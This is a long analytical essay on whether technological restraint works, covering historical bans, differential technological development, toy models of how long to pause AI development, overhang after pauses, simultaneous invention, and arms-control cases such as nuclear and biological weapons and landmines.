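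Some of the best-known successful bans have a similar weakness as evidence. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg says he thinks the ban on human reproductive cloning has held because few people want clones. The 1977 convention against weather warfare covered a technology that was limited and unreliable, and nobody has made it militarily useful since. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers is better evidence, because the weapon seemed imminent, but developers have since produced weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the protocol. Sandberg adds that all of the bans had gaps.

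Cases where a company gave up a large near-term profit are harder to find. Governments would have paid for death dust and the orbiting needles, and no company was waiting to sell either. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops did offer such profits, but only some places restrained them, and both spread elsewhere. Consumer digital audio tape is an exception, because the music industry feared piracy and managed to restrict it. So an industry can hold back a profitable product that it sees as a threat. But people soon had other ways to make digital copies.

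Companies also made money from the aerosols that damaged the ozone layer. Zahar Koretsky, who studies abandoned technologies, told Maastricht University (2019) that use of these aerosols had dropped dramatically. That is a success for restraint, although it came after companies had built and sold them, and substitutes made them easier to give up.

A defender of Maas can reply that a technology may look expensive because of restraint. Korzekwa explains that the cost of making something usually falls by a steady proportion each time total output doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings bring it down to 11% of the original. If opponents stop the technology after two doublings, the cost remains at 64%. Someone who later calls the technology too expensive will be right, but may not realise that opposition kept the cost high.

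Skills also disappear. In 2013, engineers had to redesign almost all of the F-1 engine from the Saturn V moon rocket, even though they had the original blueprints. Maas gives this example in his later essay *Technically Lost* and observes that industrial know-how can wither in little more than a decade. This is some evidence against Bostrom's expectation that neglected technologies keep getting easier to build. But Maas also lists many technologies that people lost and later rediscovered, and others they lost but found different ways to do the same job. Nobody knows the recipe for Greek fire, the Byzantine incendiary weapon, but armies have long had equivalents.

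### How far the record applies to AI

Heninger infers from geoengineering that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be created. Maas, writing in 2022, was more cautious. He listed several features that seem to have helped countries and institutions hold back on their own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He judged these features absent or weaker in AI. He also thought AI lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible, and he recommended restraint only as a backup strategy.

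Korzekwa expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture than those from geoengineering or nuclear power. He also doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI, since many researchers have already built careers in the field. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Even the restraint that countries achieved with nuclear power might not be enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world.

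Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. The largest AI data centres meet the first condition, but many companies and governments want what they produce. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that even the advantage of concentrated hardware may not last. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and once a dangerous model existed, nobody could verify that it had been deleted.

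### A sample that could settle the question

Kelly charted bans that had already ended. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. In both collections, the outcome helped determine which cases were included, so each can be accurate and still provide little evidence of how often restraint works.

A better test would use technologies chosen without regard to whether they were later built. Researchers could take proposals from a particular year, such as 1960, and have engineers who don't know the outcomes rate each one for feasibility, cost and likely profit. The researchers could then record which proposals met organised opposition and which were built within fifty years.

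Suppose the sample contains 100 proposals that met opposition and 100 equally promising ones that did not. After fifty years, 40 of the opposed technologies and 30 of the others remain unbuilt. Maas could list the 40 and Kelly the 60 that were built, but opposition would account for only about ten of the 40. With groups this small, even that difference could easily be chance. If opponents mostly target technologies that are about to succeed, a simple comparison will also understate the effect of opposition, and researchers would have to correct for that.

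Patent files come fairly close to such a sample, because inventors apply before anyone knows how their inventions will turn out. Since 1952, the Invention Secrecy Act has let the US government order secrecy for patent applications that could harm national security. Sandberg reports that these orders appear to have kept technologies out of the public domain and reduced later invention and commercial use even after the government lifted them. However, officials chose which inventions to suppress, and the finding does not show whether a rival state developed the same thing in secret.

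## The view that buying time is the purpose

A person can expect a technology to arrive eventually and still want it to arrive later, as Bostrom does with dangerous technologies. People who agree with him judge a ten-year delay by what happens in those ten years.

### The order of arrival

Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that a ban on a commercially valuable technology could be fully enforced, at least if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal with tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild. He therefore wanted defences against such robots in place before many states or groups could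 build them. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes this passage and finds it too dismissive of bans. He points out that the locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them.

The order in which technologies arrive matters because a dangerous technology is most dangerous while nobody can defend against it. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when people discover an easy means of destruction and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 2040 and the defence in 2050. Postponing both by ten years still leaves the world exposed for ten years, whereas postponing only the weapon removes the gap. A general slowdown of science therefore achieves little of what Bostrom wants.

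Sandberg imagines inventions arriving in a different order. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that if they had come first, they would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living off the planet by the time anyone could fight a nuclear war. Nobody can check these scenarios, but they illustrate how two inventions can be equally inevitable and still do much less harm in one order than in the other.

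Engineers can provide protection by modifying the dangerous technology, as when the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s. They can also add a defence without changing the technology, or develop a substitute that does the same job with less risk. Sandberg warns that protection often fails if it comes late. Military officers resented the coded locks, which took years to be used properly, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

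Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea at length in a 2022 preprint. In the published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they point to low-emission energy as evidence that people can manage the timing of technologies to reduce harm. They think people can sometimes meet the approach's two requirements, which are to foresee a technology's effects and to change when it arrives relative to others. Encryption is a clear example of how delay could help. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working on replacements that would resist it. If quantum computers took five years longer than expected, these groups would have more time to work on the replacements.

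Sandberg has more hope for speeding up protective technologies than for slowing dangerous ones, partly because it requires less agreement. Preventing a dangerous technology requires every capable group to hold back. If 20 groups each independently have a 5% chance of going ahead by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A protective technology needs only one willing funder. Researchers also welcome new grants but fight cuts. However, a defence may take longer to develop than the weapon, in which case speeding it up may not be enough without also delaying the weapon.

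### Deciding what counts as protection

Nielsen supports the aim but doubts that people can tell which technologies serve it. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, a seemingly defensive missile shield, would make an American first strike more likely because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering among the technologies to avoid, while others count geoengineering as protection against climate change. A vaccine can also help an attacker who keeps it for his own side.

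The most awkward example is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2002 Bostrom thought it especially worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology existed. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger people are discussing. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology, and fewer about AI.

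Experts have misjudged weapons too. Hiram Maxim predicted that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on radar reflection secret, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth aircraft. Sandberg still thinks some cases are fairly obvious, such as a new poison that persists in the environment. He trusts predictions more when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves gradually. Long before they built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

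Nielsen concludes that independent evaluators should keep reviewing these judgements. That is sensible, but a campaign to delay a technology may need years of consistent support. If half its supporters decide midway that the technology is protective, the delay could end before anyone has made good use of it.

### What a delay is worth

A small model shows when waiting pays. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Count the loss from a disaster as 1, and let *p* be the chance of disaster if the technology arrives now. Suppose preparation reduces that chance at a steady rate *r*, so that after a delay of *T* years it is *p*·e^(−*rT*). Waiting costs *c* a year, in the same units as the disaster, because people go without the benefits. The total expected loss is

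*p*·e^(−*rT*) + *cT*.

At first, waiting removes expected loss at a rate of *pr* a year and adds it at a rate of *c*, so a delay is worthwhile only if *pr* exceeds *c*. Later years remove less because less risk remains. The best time to stop waiting is when the yearly reduction has fallen to *c*, at *T* = (1/*r*)·ln(*pr*/*c*).

With *p* = 0.1, *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.002, the best delay is about 16 years. The chance of disaster falls from 10% to 2%, and the total expected loss, including the loss from waiting, falls from 0.1 to about 0.052. Beyond 16 years the total rises again, and at about 50 years it is back to 0.1. If *c* is 0.02 instead, even the first year of waiting adds more expected loss than it removes, so the best delay is zero.

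The table keeps *p* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.002 and changes only how fast people make the technology safer.

| Rate of safety progress (*r*) | Best delay | Chance of disaster on arrival | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | None | 10% | 0.100 |
| 0.03 | 14 years | 6.7% | 0.094 |
| 0.05 | 18 years | 4.0% | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 16 years | 2.0% | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 9 years | 0.7% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 4 years | 0.2% | 0.010 |

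The longest delays make sense when preparation progresses at a moderate rate. If it works quickly, people finish most of it in a few years, and if it hardly works, there is no reason to wait for it. Advocates of a long pause therefore have to show that people would use the time and that they could not do the work much faster. Grace reports the objection that safety work may be nearly useless until just before the dangerous system exists. If so, *r* is close to zero for now, and a delay today achieves much less than the same delay later.

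### The cost in lives

In the model, *c* can stand for people who die waiting for the technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that 170,000 people die each day. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could find cures for most of what kills them, and he compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and asks how long they could expect to live under different policies.

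He first compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives them an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average remaining life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

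Few people who want to buy time would choose "never", so Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. He uses the same falling curve for the chance of disaster, but works out the cost of waiting from mortality. Writing *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400), he finds that the best wait is (1/*r*)·ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)), or zero if that is negative. His formula gives these waits:

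| Initial chance of disaster | Falls by 1% of its value a year | Falls by 10% | Falls by 50% | Falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal delay in Bostrom's model is zero for the same *p* and *r* that produced a 16-year delay in the illustration, mainly because each year of waiting loses about 0.024 in his model, twelve times the 0.002 assumed in the illustration. So two people can agree about how dangerous a technology is and how fast it is getting safer, and still disagree about whether to pause it.

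Bostrom's death rate is probably too high for short delays. He assumes a constant 2.5% a year by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, but most people now alive will die several decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of a world population of eight billion. With 0.8% in his formula, a 10% risk and *r* = 0.1, the best wait is about four years instead of none. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive rises as they age. The correction makes a brief delay easier to justify, but it helps much less to justify one that lasts decades.

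Other changes to the model matter less. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years of life at 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Assuming that life after the launch would be much better than life now shortens most waits. The old and the sick have most to lose from waiting, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. If a medical breakthrough cut death rates without superintelligence, everyone could wait longer.

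Leaving out future generations makes a larger difference. If a disaster also prevents billions of later lives, the loss from waiting a year is tiny by comparison, so *c* shrinks. In the illustration, each tenfold cut in *c* adds 23 years to the best delay when *r* is 0.1. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he said that he had left that analysis for future work and that it might never get done.

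The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe may kill him before he is 65. So counting only people alive now does not by itself favour speed. Even under Bostrom's assumptions, someone who believes that the initial risk is 80%, and that researchers can reduce it by a tenth each year, should want to wait about 14 years.

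Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then examine it, test it and use it to help with the research. He assumes that safety work progresses very rapidly for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. In his scenarios, a pause of a few months or years at that point is often worthwhile, and in some it is worth hurrying to reach that point. But he doesn't derive this pattern of progress from evidence. Hurrying also gives governments less time to agree on a pause, and a company with a finished system has strong reasons to skip the pause.

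### Whether the lost time comes back

A pause may also achieve little if developers make up the lost time afterwards. If every AI laboratory stopped improving its systems for five years while chipmakers kept improving their chips, the resulting overhang might let progress jump towards where it would have been without the pause. That could be worse than steady progress, because safety researchers would have less time to study each new system and the public would have less time to get used to it.

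Even if progress fully caught up after a pause, some dangerous capabilities would still have been delayed. One due in the second year of the pause would arrive three years late, while one due in the eighth year would arrive on time, after a more sudden rise in capabilities. The effect of a pause on a particular danger therefore depends on when that danger would otherwise have appeared, which is hard to know in advance.

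In 2023 Heninger, who studied the three restrained technologies for AI Impacts, looked for overhang in other fields. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries. He was looking for a clear trend, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then rapid growth back to the trend as developers took advantage of better inputs. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed.

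He found one near match, the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made no great progress until 1963. Jet engines improved in the meantime, but the armed forces used them first, and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend.

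Other promising graphs turned out to show something else. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but the cause was technical. The next generation needed three design changes at once, while most had needed one. America banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Heninger could not find production costs from before and after the ban, but people drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

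He offers some reasons why catch-up might be rare, which he calls speculative. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the people who won it will usually fight to extend it. The 1970s pause on recombinant DNA experiments, for instance, gave way to strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back, and reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Cars built for speed records are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without them, but AI is one of the main uses for the chips it depends on. If AI companies stopped buying chips, chipmakers would probably improve them more slowly.

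Heninger concludes that progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, although he still considers overhang plausible. His evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of graphs he searched, because he doesn't say how many of them contained an externally caused pause. If only three did, one near match would be a third of the relevant cases. Many of the graphs also had no clear trend, so catch-up would have been hard to see. The land speed record attracted little money, and Heninger thinks that if it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner, and growth would have been steadier.

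Warships are a possible second case. Treaties limited them between the world wars, and the United States then built them very quickly during the Second World War. A reader suggested the case to Heninger, who found signs of catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one. But he came to distrust the figures and thought a navy's size mostly reflects how much a country decides to spend on it.

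His explanation for the lack of overhang may also worry people who want only a short pause. If temporary bans tend to become permanent, a sudden jump in progress after a ban is less of a concern, but a pause meant to be brief is more likely to become a lasting ban. Bostrom lists both outcomes as dangers.

The earlier illustration shows how much overhang would make a pause a mistake. With *r* = 0.1, a ten-year pause reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 3.7%, with a loss of 0.02. A sudden jump afterwards would have to more than double the remaining risk to make the pause a mistake. If *r* is only 0.03, the risk falls to 7.4%, and a jump that raised it from there to about 8% would be enough. Overhang is therefore most damaging when people use the pause badly.

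### Applying this to AI

Grace counts several things as slowing AI down: reducing the general pace, moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident that they are safe. Moving people and money is a way to change the order in which technologies arrive. The other two change that order only if safety research continues while other work slows or stops.

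An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. With the illustration's first set of numbers, a six-month pause would lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.5%, with an offsetting loss of 0.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but it isn't trivial if the disaster is human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has asked for an extra year or two, which would yield a gain of about 0.8 to 1.4 points on the same assumptions. All of these gains disappear or become losses if *r* is 0.02 or less.

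A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Bostrom makes a more technical argument for deciding by evidence. In his model, developers do not know whether a system's risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and they test the system each time their safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk. The developers do better by launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures than by fixing a date at the start.

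Such tests would be crude, because a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four times out of five. They are much better at exposing terrible systems than at certifying safe ones, and they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. Conversely, if a condition is so demanding that nothing could satisfy it, the moratorium becomes a ban in practice.

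Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been more useful. Even an unsuccessful call for a pause can discredit the people who made it if no catastrophe follows, but it may also lead governments or companies to spend more on safety as a milder alternative.

The effects also depend on who pauses. A government can make a pause last longer than a company can, but it may exempt military work and so push development into secret programmes with less democratic oversight. An international agreement could cover that work too if inspectors could verify compliance. Bostrom worries that a temporary stop under such an agreement could easily become permanent, because development would have nowhere left to continue. For two equally advanced countries, he suggests suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps while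 inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training in 2026. A company can pause alone without a new regulator or treaty. Bostrom finds this sort of pause relatively attractive when the company is ahead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. That also means it can't buy much time, since he estimates that the leading company is a few months ahead.

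Heninger's reasons for doubting overhang also apply poorly to a brief pause by one company. Such a pause is unlikely to drive investors out of AI or reduce the demand for chips, so the company can resume with better hardware. How much the pause delays the technology itself depends on what the company's competitors do in the meantime.

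## Whether a rival builds what others give up

How long a technology is delayed when one party stops work depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which somebody else does that work instead. If a laboratory stops and its nearest competitor is a month behind, the technology arrives about a month late. If nobody else is trying to build it, the delay may last decades. People who think replaceability is usually high point to inventions that several people made at about the same time, and to states that are afraid to let a rival get ahead.

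### Inventions made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray, who had been working on one independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made. For example, five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Kelly quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The sociologist Robert Merton drew on 264 cases in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961).

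In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) says that almost every significant invention was made by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. He thinks this happens because inventors respond to the same demand, work with the same knowledge and are bound by the same physics. If batteries become cheaper, for example, many people will think of putting them in portable devices. In his view, the exceptions are often accidental inventions.

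Howells and Katznelson criticized Lemley's history in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), published on IPWatchdog. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley answered that nothing they had found cast doubt on his main point, that famous inventors made incremental improvements, often at about the same time as lesser-known inventors. Howells and Katznelson replied on IPWatchdog that he had not checked whether the cases in his sources were really inventions or whether they were simultaneous.

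Even if Lemley is right, the rivals may have been building different things. He reports that James Watt's broad patent on the steam engine drove other inventors to try different designs, and that one of these finally made steam engines practical. Blocking one inventor can therefore change which version of a technology people get, even if it barely changes when they get it.

### How common such coincidences are

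A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how often they happen, because its compilers went looking for them. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that start from a whole field instead. In structural biology, where researchers submit nearly all their protein models to a shared database, more than one team independently worked out the structure in 2.9% of cases. Clancy thinks 2–3% is a plausible rate for scientific papers in general. The rate looks far lower for American patents, since only about 0.02% of successful applications led to a formal dispute over who invented something first.

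Major inventions attract rival efforts much more often. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and searched for other people who had worked on each. He found them for 105, though he counted failed attempts and unbuilt designs if the idea could plausibly have worked. For 72 inventions, or 38% of the total, more than one effort succeeded or came close. Clancy's evidence suggests the rate is higher for major inventions because scientists crowd into work they expect to be important. In one study, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

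Potter's sample still contains only things that somebody invented. Suppose the number of people who successfully make each possible invention in a given period follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. Then 37% of possible inventions have no inventor, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. A historian would find that 42% of the inventions that were made had two or more inventors, which is close to Potter's figure, but would have no record of the 37% of possible inventions that nobody made.

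The real numbers are probably more uneven. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for breakthrough papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each did with Kurt Gödel's work. They found that a few problems had many breakthroughs and most had few, which does not fit a Poisson distribution. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But they selected papers that had succeeded, so they cannot tell how many equally good ideas nobody had.

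A count of duplicates is also biased in the other direction, because rivals usually drop the work once someone announces a discovery. The count leaves out everyone who would have finished a year or two later. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others were working on it without success. They therefore can't tell how many competent people it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number too far, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

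### Months or decades

For anyone who wants to stop a technology, the time between the first inventor and the second is more informative than the number of coincidences, but Potter did not measure that time. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, but a decade is too coarse to distinguish a useless intervention from a valuable one.

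The gap between rival inventors varies widely. Bell and Gray filed their telephone patent papers within hours of each other, although neither man's papers amounted to a working telephone service. Gustaf de Laval invented a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons invented a different type in 1884. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, but he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of his day.

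If the runner-up is three months behind and carries on, blocking the leader delays the technology by at most about three months. Where there is no obvious runner-up, Clancy's rates give a rough idea of the delay. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else makes the discovery, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, which Clancy suggests for important ideas, this falls to 12%. So the ideas most likely to stay undiscovered are those whose importance nobody recognises in advance, and nobody would think of banning those.

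Clancy also looks at periods when scientists were cut off from each other. During the First World War, research on the two sides diverged more each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed some subjects that Americans barely touched, and a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Neither side was trying to avoid the other's discoveries, so these cases suggest that long gaps between one side's discovery and the other's can occur even without restraint.

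An apparent rival may also depend on the leader. Thomas Hancock seems to have started on his process for vulcanising rubber only after he had examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. If Goodyear had given up, Hancock might never have begun. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but spies had given its scientists American secrets, and Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima. If the Americans had held back, the Soviet bomb would probably have come later.

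### Competition as a filter

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, that could make restraint fail even if inventors seldom duplicated each other's work. If some states adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger, the states that declined it must copy them, accept a weaker position or risk conquest. Eventually most of the surviving powers are adopters, whatever their people originally thought of the technology.

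Once one state adopts a technology, others come under pressure to adopt it too, and they don't have to invent it themselves. Milner and Solstad point out in *Technological Change and the International System* that states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad. They argue that states adopt it faster when the international system is more competitive, because leaders fear attack or coercion.

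Japan's long restriction of firearms, one of the cases in Maas's catalogue, fits this account quite well. The restriction lasted while Japan had little to fear from foreign armies. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

Competition tends to push rivals to build what others give up, but only under certain conditions, and Dafoe thinks the most important is scale. Competition may explain why most large states industrialised, but not why one town kept out a railway. The pressure also depends on whether a technology gives one rival an advantage over another. A weapon that adds nothing to what a state already has gives it no advantage, and a state with a powerful ally may be safe without the newest weapons. If rivals can agree to hold back together and check on each other, neither gains an advantage.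 Weapons are the hardest test of restraint because the competitive pressure to build them is greatest.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

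The gap between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned there might be and the actual nine overstates what policy achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and forecasts at the time relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, though many of these may not have wanted one. But some did start work towards one. Sweden prepared for a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s before dropping the idea, South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Argentina and Brazil, which had worried about each other, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991.

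Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. This record may overstate the treaty's effect, because a country that does not want a bomb gives up nothing by signing. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that states already willing to forgo the bomb are more likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue it.

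Other researchers give more credit to the United States. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, found that states were less likely to seek nuclear weapons if a nuclear power had promised to defend them. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programs. This success is easy to overlook because the United States never has to sanction the countries it deters.

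The bomb is also hard to build. Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those three took about 17 years. Hymans mostly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists.

Nobody can say exactly how much each explanation contributed, because there are only a few dozen cases and the explanations overlap. For example, West Germany and Japan joined the treaty while under American protection. A treaty member that seeks the bomb must hide its work from inspectors and foreign suppliers, so some of the cost and delay that Hymans describes may be due to the treaty. Still, these studies together make it hard to believe that every country able to build the bomb was bound to do so.

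Dafoe's mechanism has some support here too. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full operational control of those weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but other governments may well conclude that giving them up left it open to attack. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011 after NATO air forces intervened against him. Sweden went without nuclear weapons for decades and was not attacked, and it joined NATO in 2024. Allies can reduce some of the danger of restraint for a country that trusts them.

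### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors, yet it secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount this history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

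Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mostly through accidents and defectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The violation had lasted for most of the treaty's existence.

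This is among the clearest historical cases of a rival building what another country gave up. The Soviet Union built the weapons on a huge scale, despite a treaty it had helped to create. Some Soviet officials apparently did not believe that the Americans had really stopped.

But the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from cheating. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it lost no territory or allies by giving up biological ones. Nixon's advisers had judged biological weapons unreliable and of little military use to a nuclear power. It can therefore make sense for a country to give up a weapon even if its rival cheats, as long as the weapon would add little to what the country already has. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk also showed that a secret programme can endanger the people who live near it long before any war.

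### Blinding lasers and landmines

A protocol adopted in 1995 bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. At the time, the United States had several laser projects that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering a portable device for export. In September of that year, a few weeks before diplomats adopted the protocol, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind. Nobody has confirmed the use of such a weapon in war.

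Governments gave up rather little, however. Besides dazzling lasers, the protocol allows lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these blind someone by accident. Armies also had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. And the United States had reason to fear imitation, because a fairly cheap blinding weapon would have been as useful against American troops as to them.

Anti-personnel mines were already in use worldwide when the Ottawa Convention banned them in 1997. More than 160 states joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. For over two decades, most members kept to the ban even though some of their potential enemies had not accepted it.

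Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five of Russia's neighbours to leave the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Their governments said they needed every available means of defending their borders against an enemy that uses mines freely. This fits Dafoe's mechanism, which predicts that the states most exposed to a rival will be the first to abandon restraint. But Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. The five countries that left had all been members for more than a decade, so the ban had delayed their return to mines by years.

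### Seeing a violation and wanting the weapon

The four cases differ in how outsiders could discover cheating and in what the weapon offered to a state that had it.

| Weapon | What could reveal a violation | What made the weapon attractive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Inspections, large plants and test explosions | It could deter an invasion | Nine states have it, and many others dropped their programmes |
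| Biological | Accidents and defectors | It added little for a state with nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union cheated for most of two decades |
| Blinding laser | Eye injuries after use | It did little that other weapons could not | Nobody has confirmed its use in war |
| Anti-personnel mine | Casualties and mines left in the ground | It was a cheap way to defend a long border | Most members complied, and five European states left |

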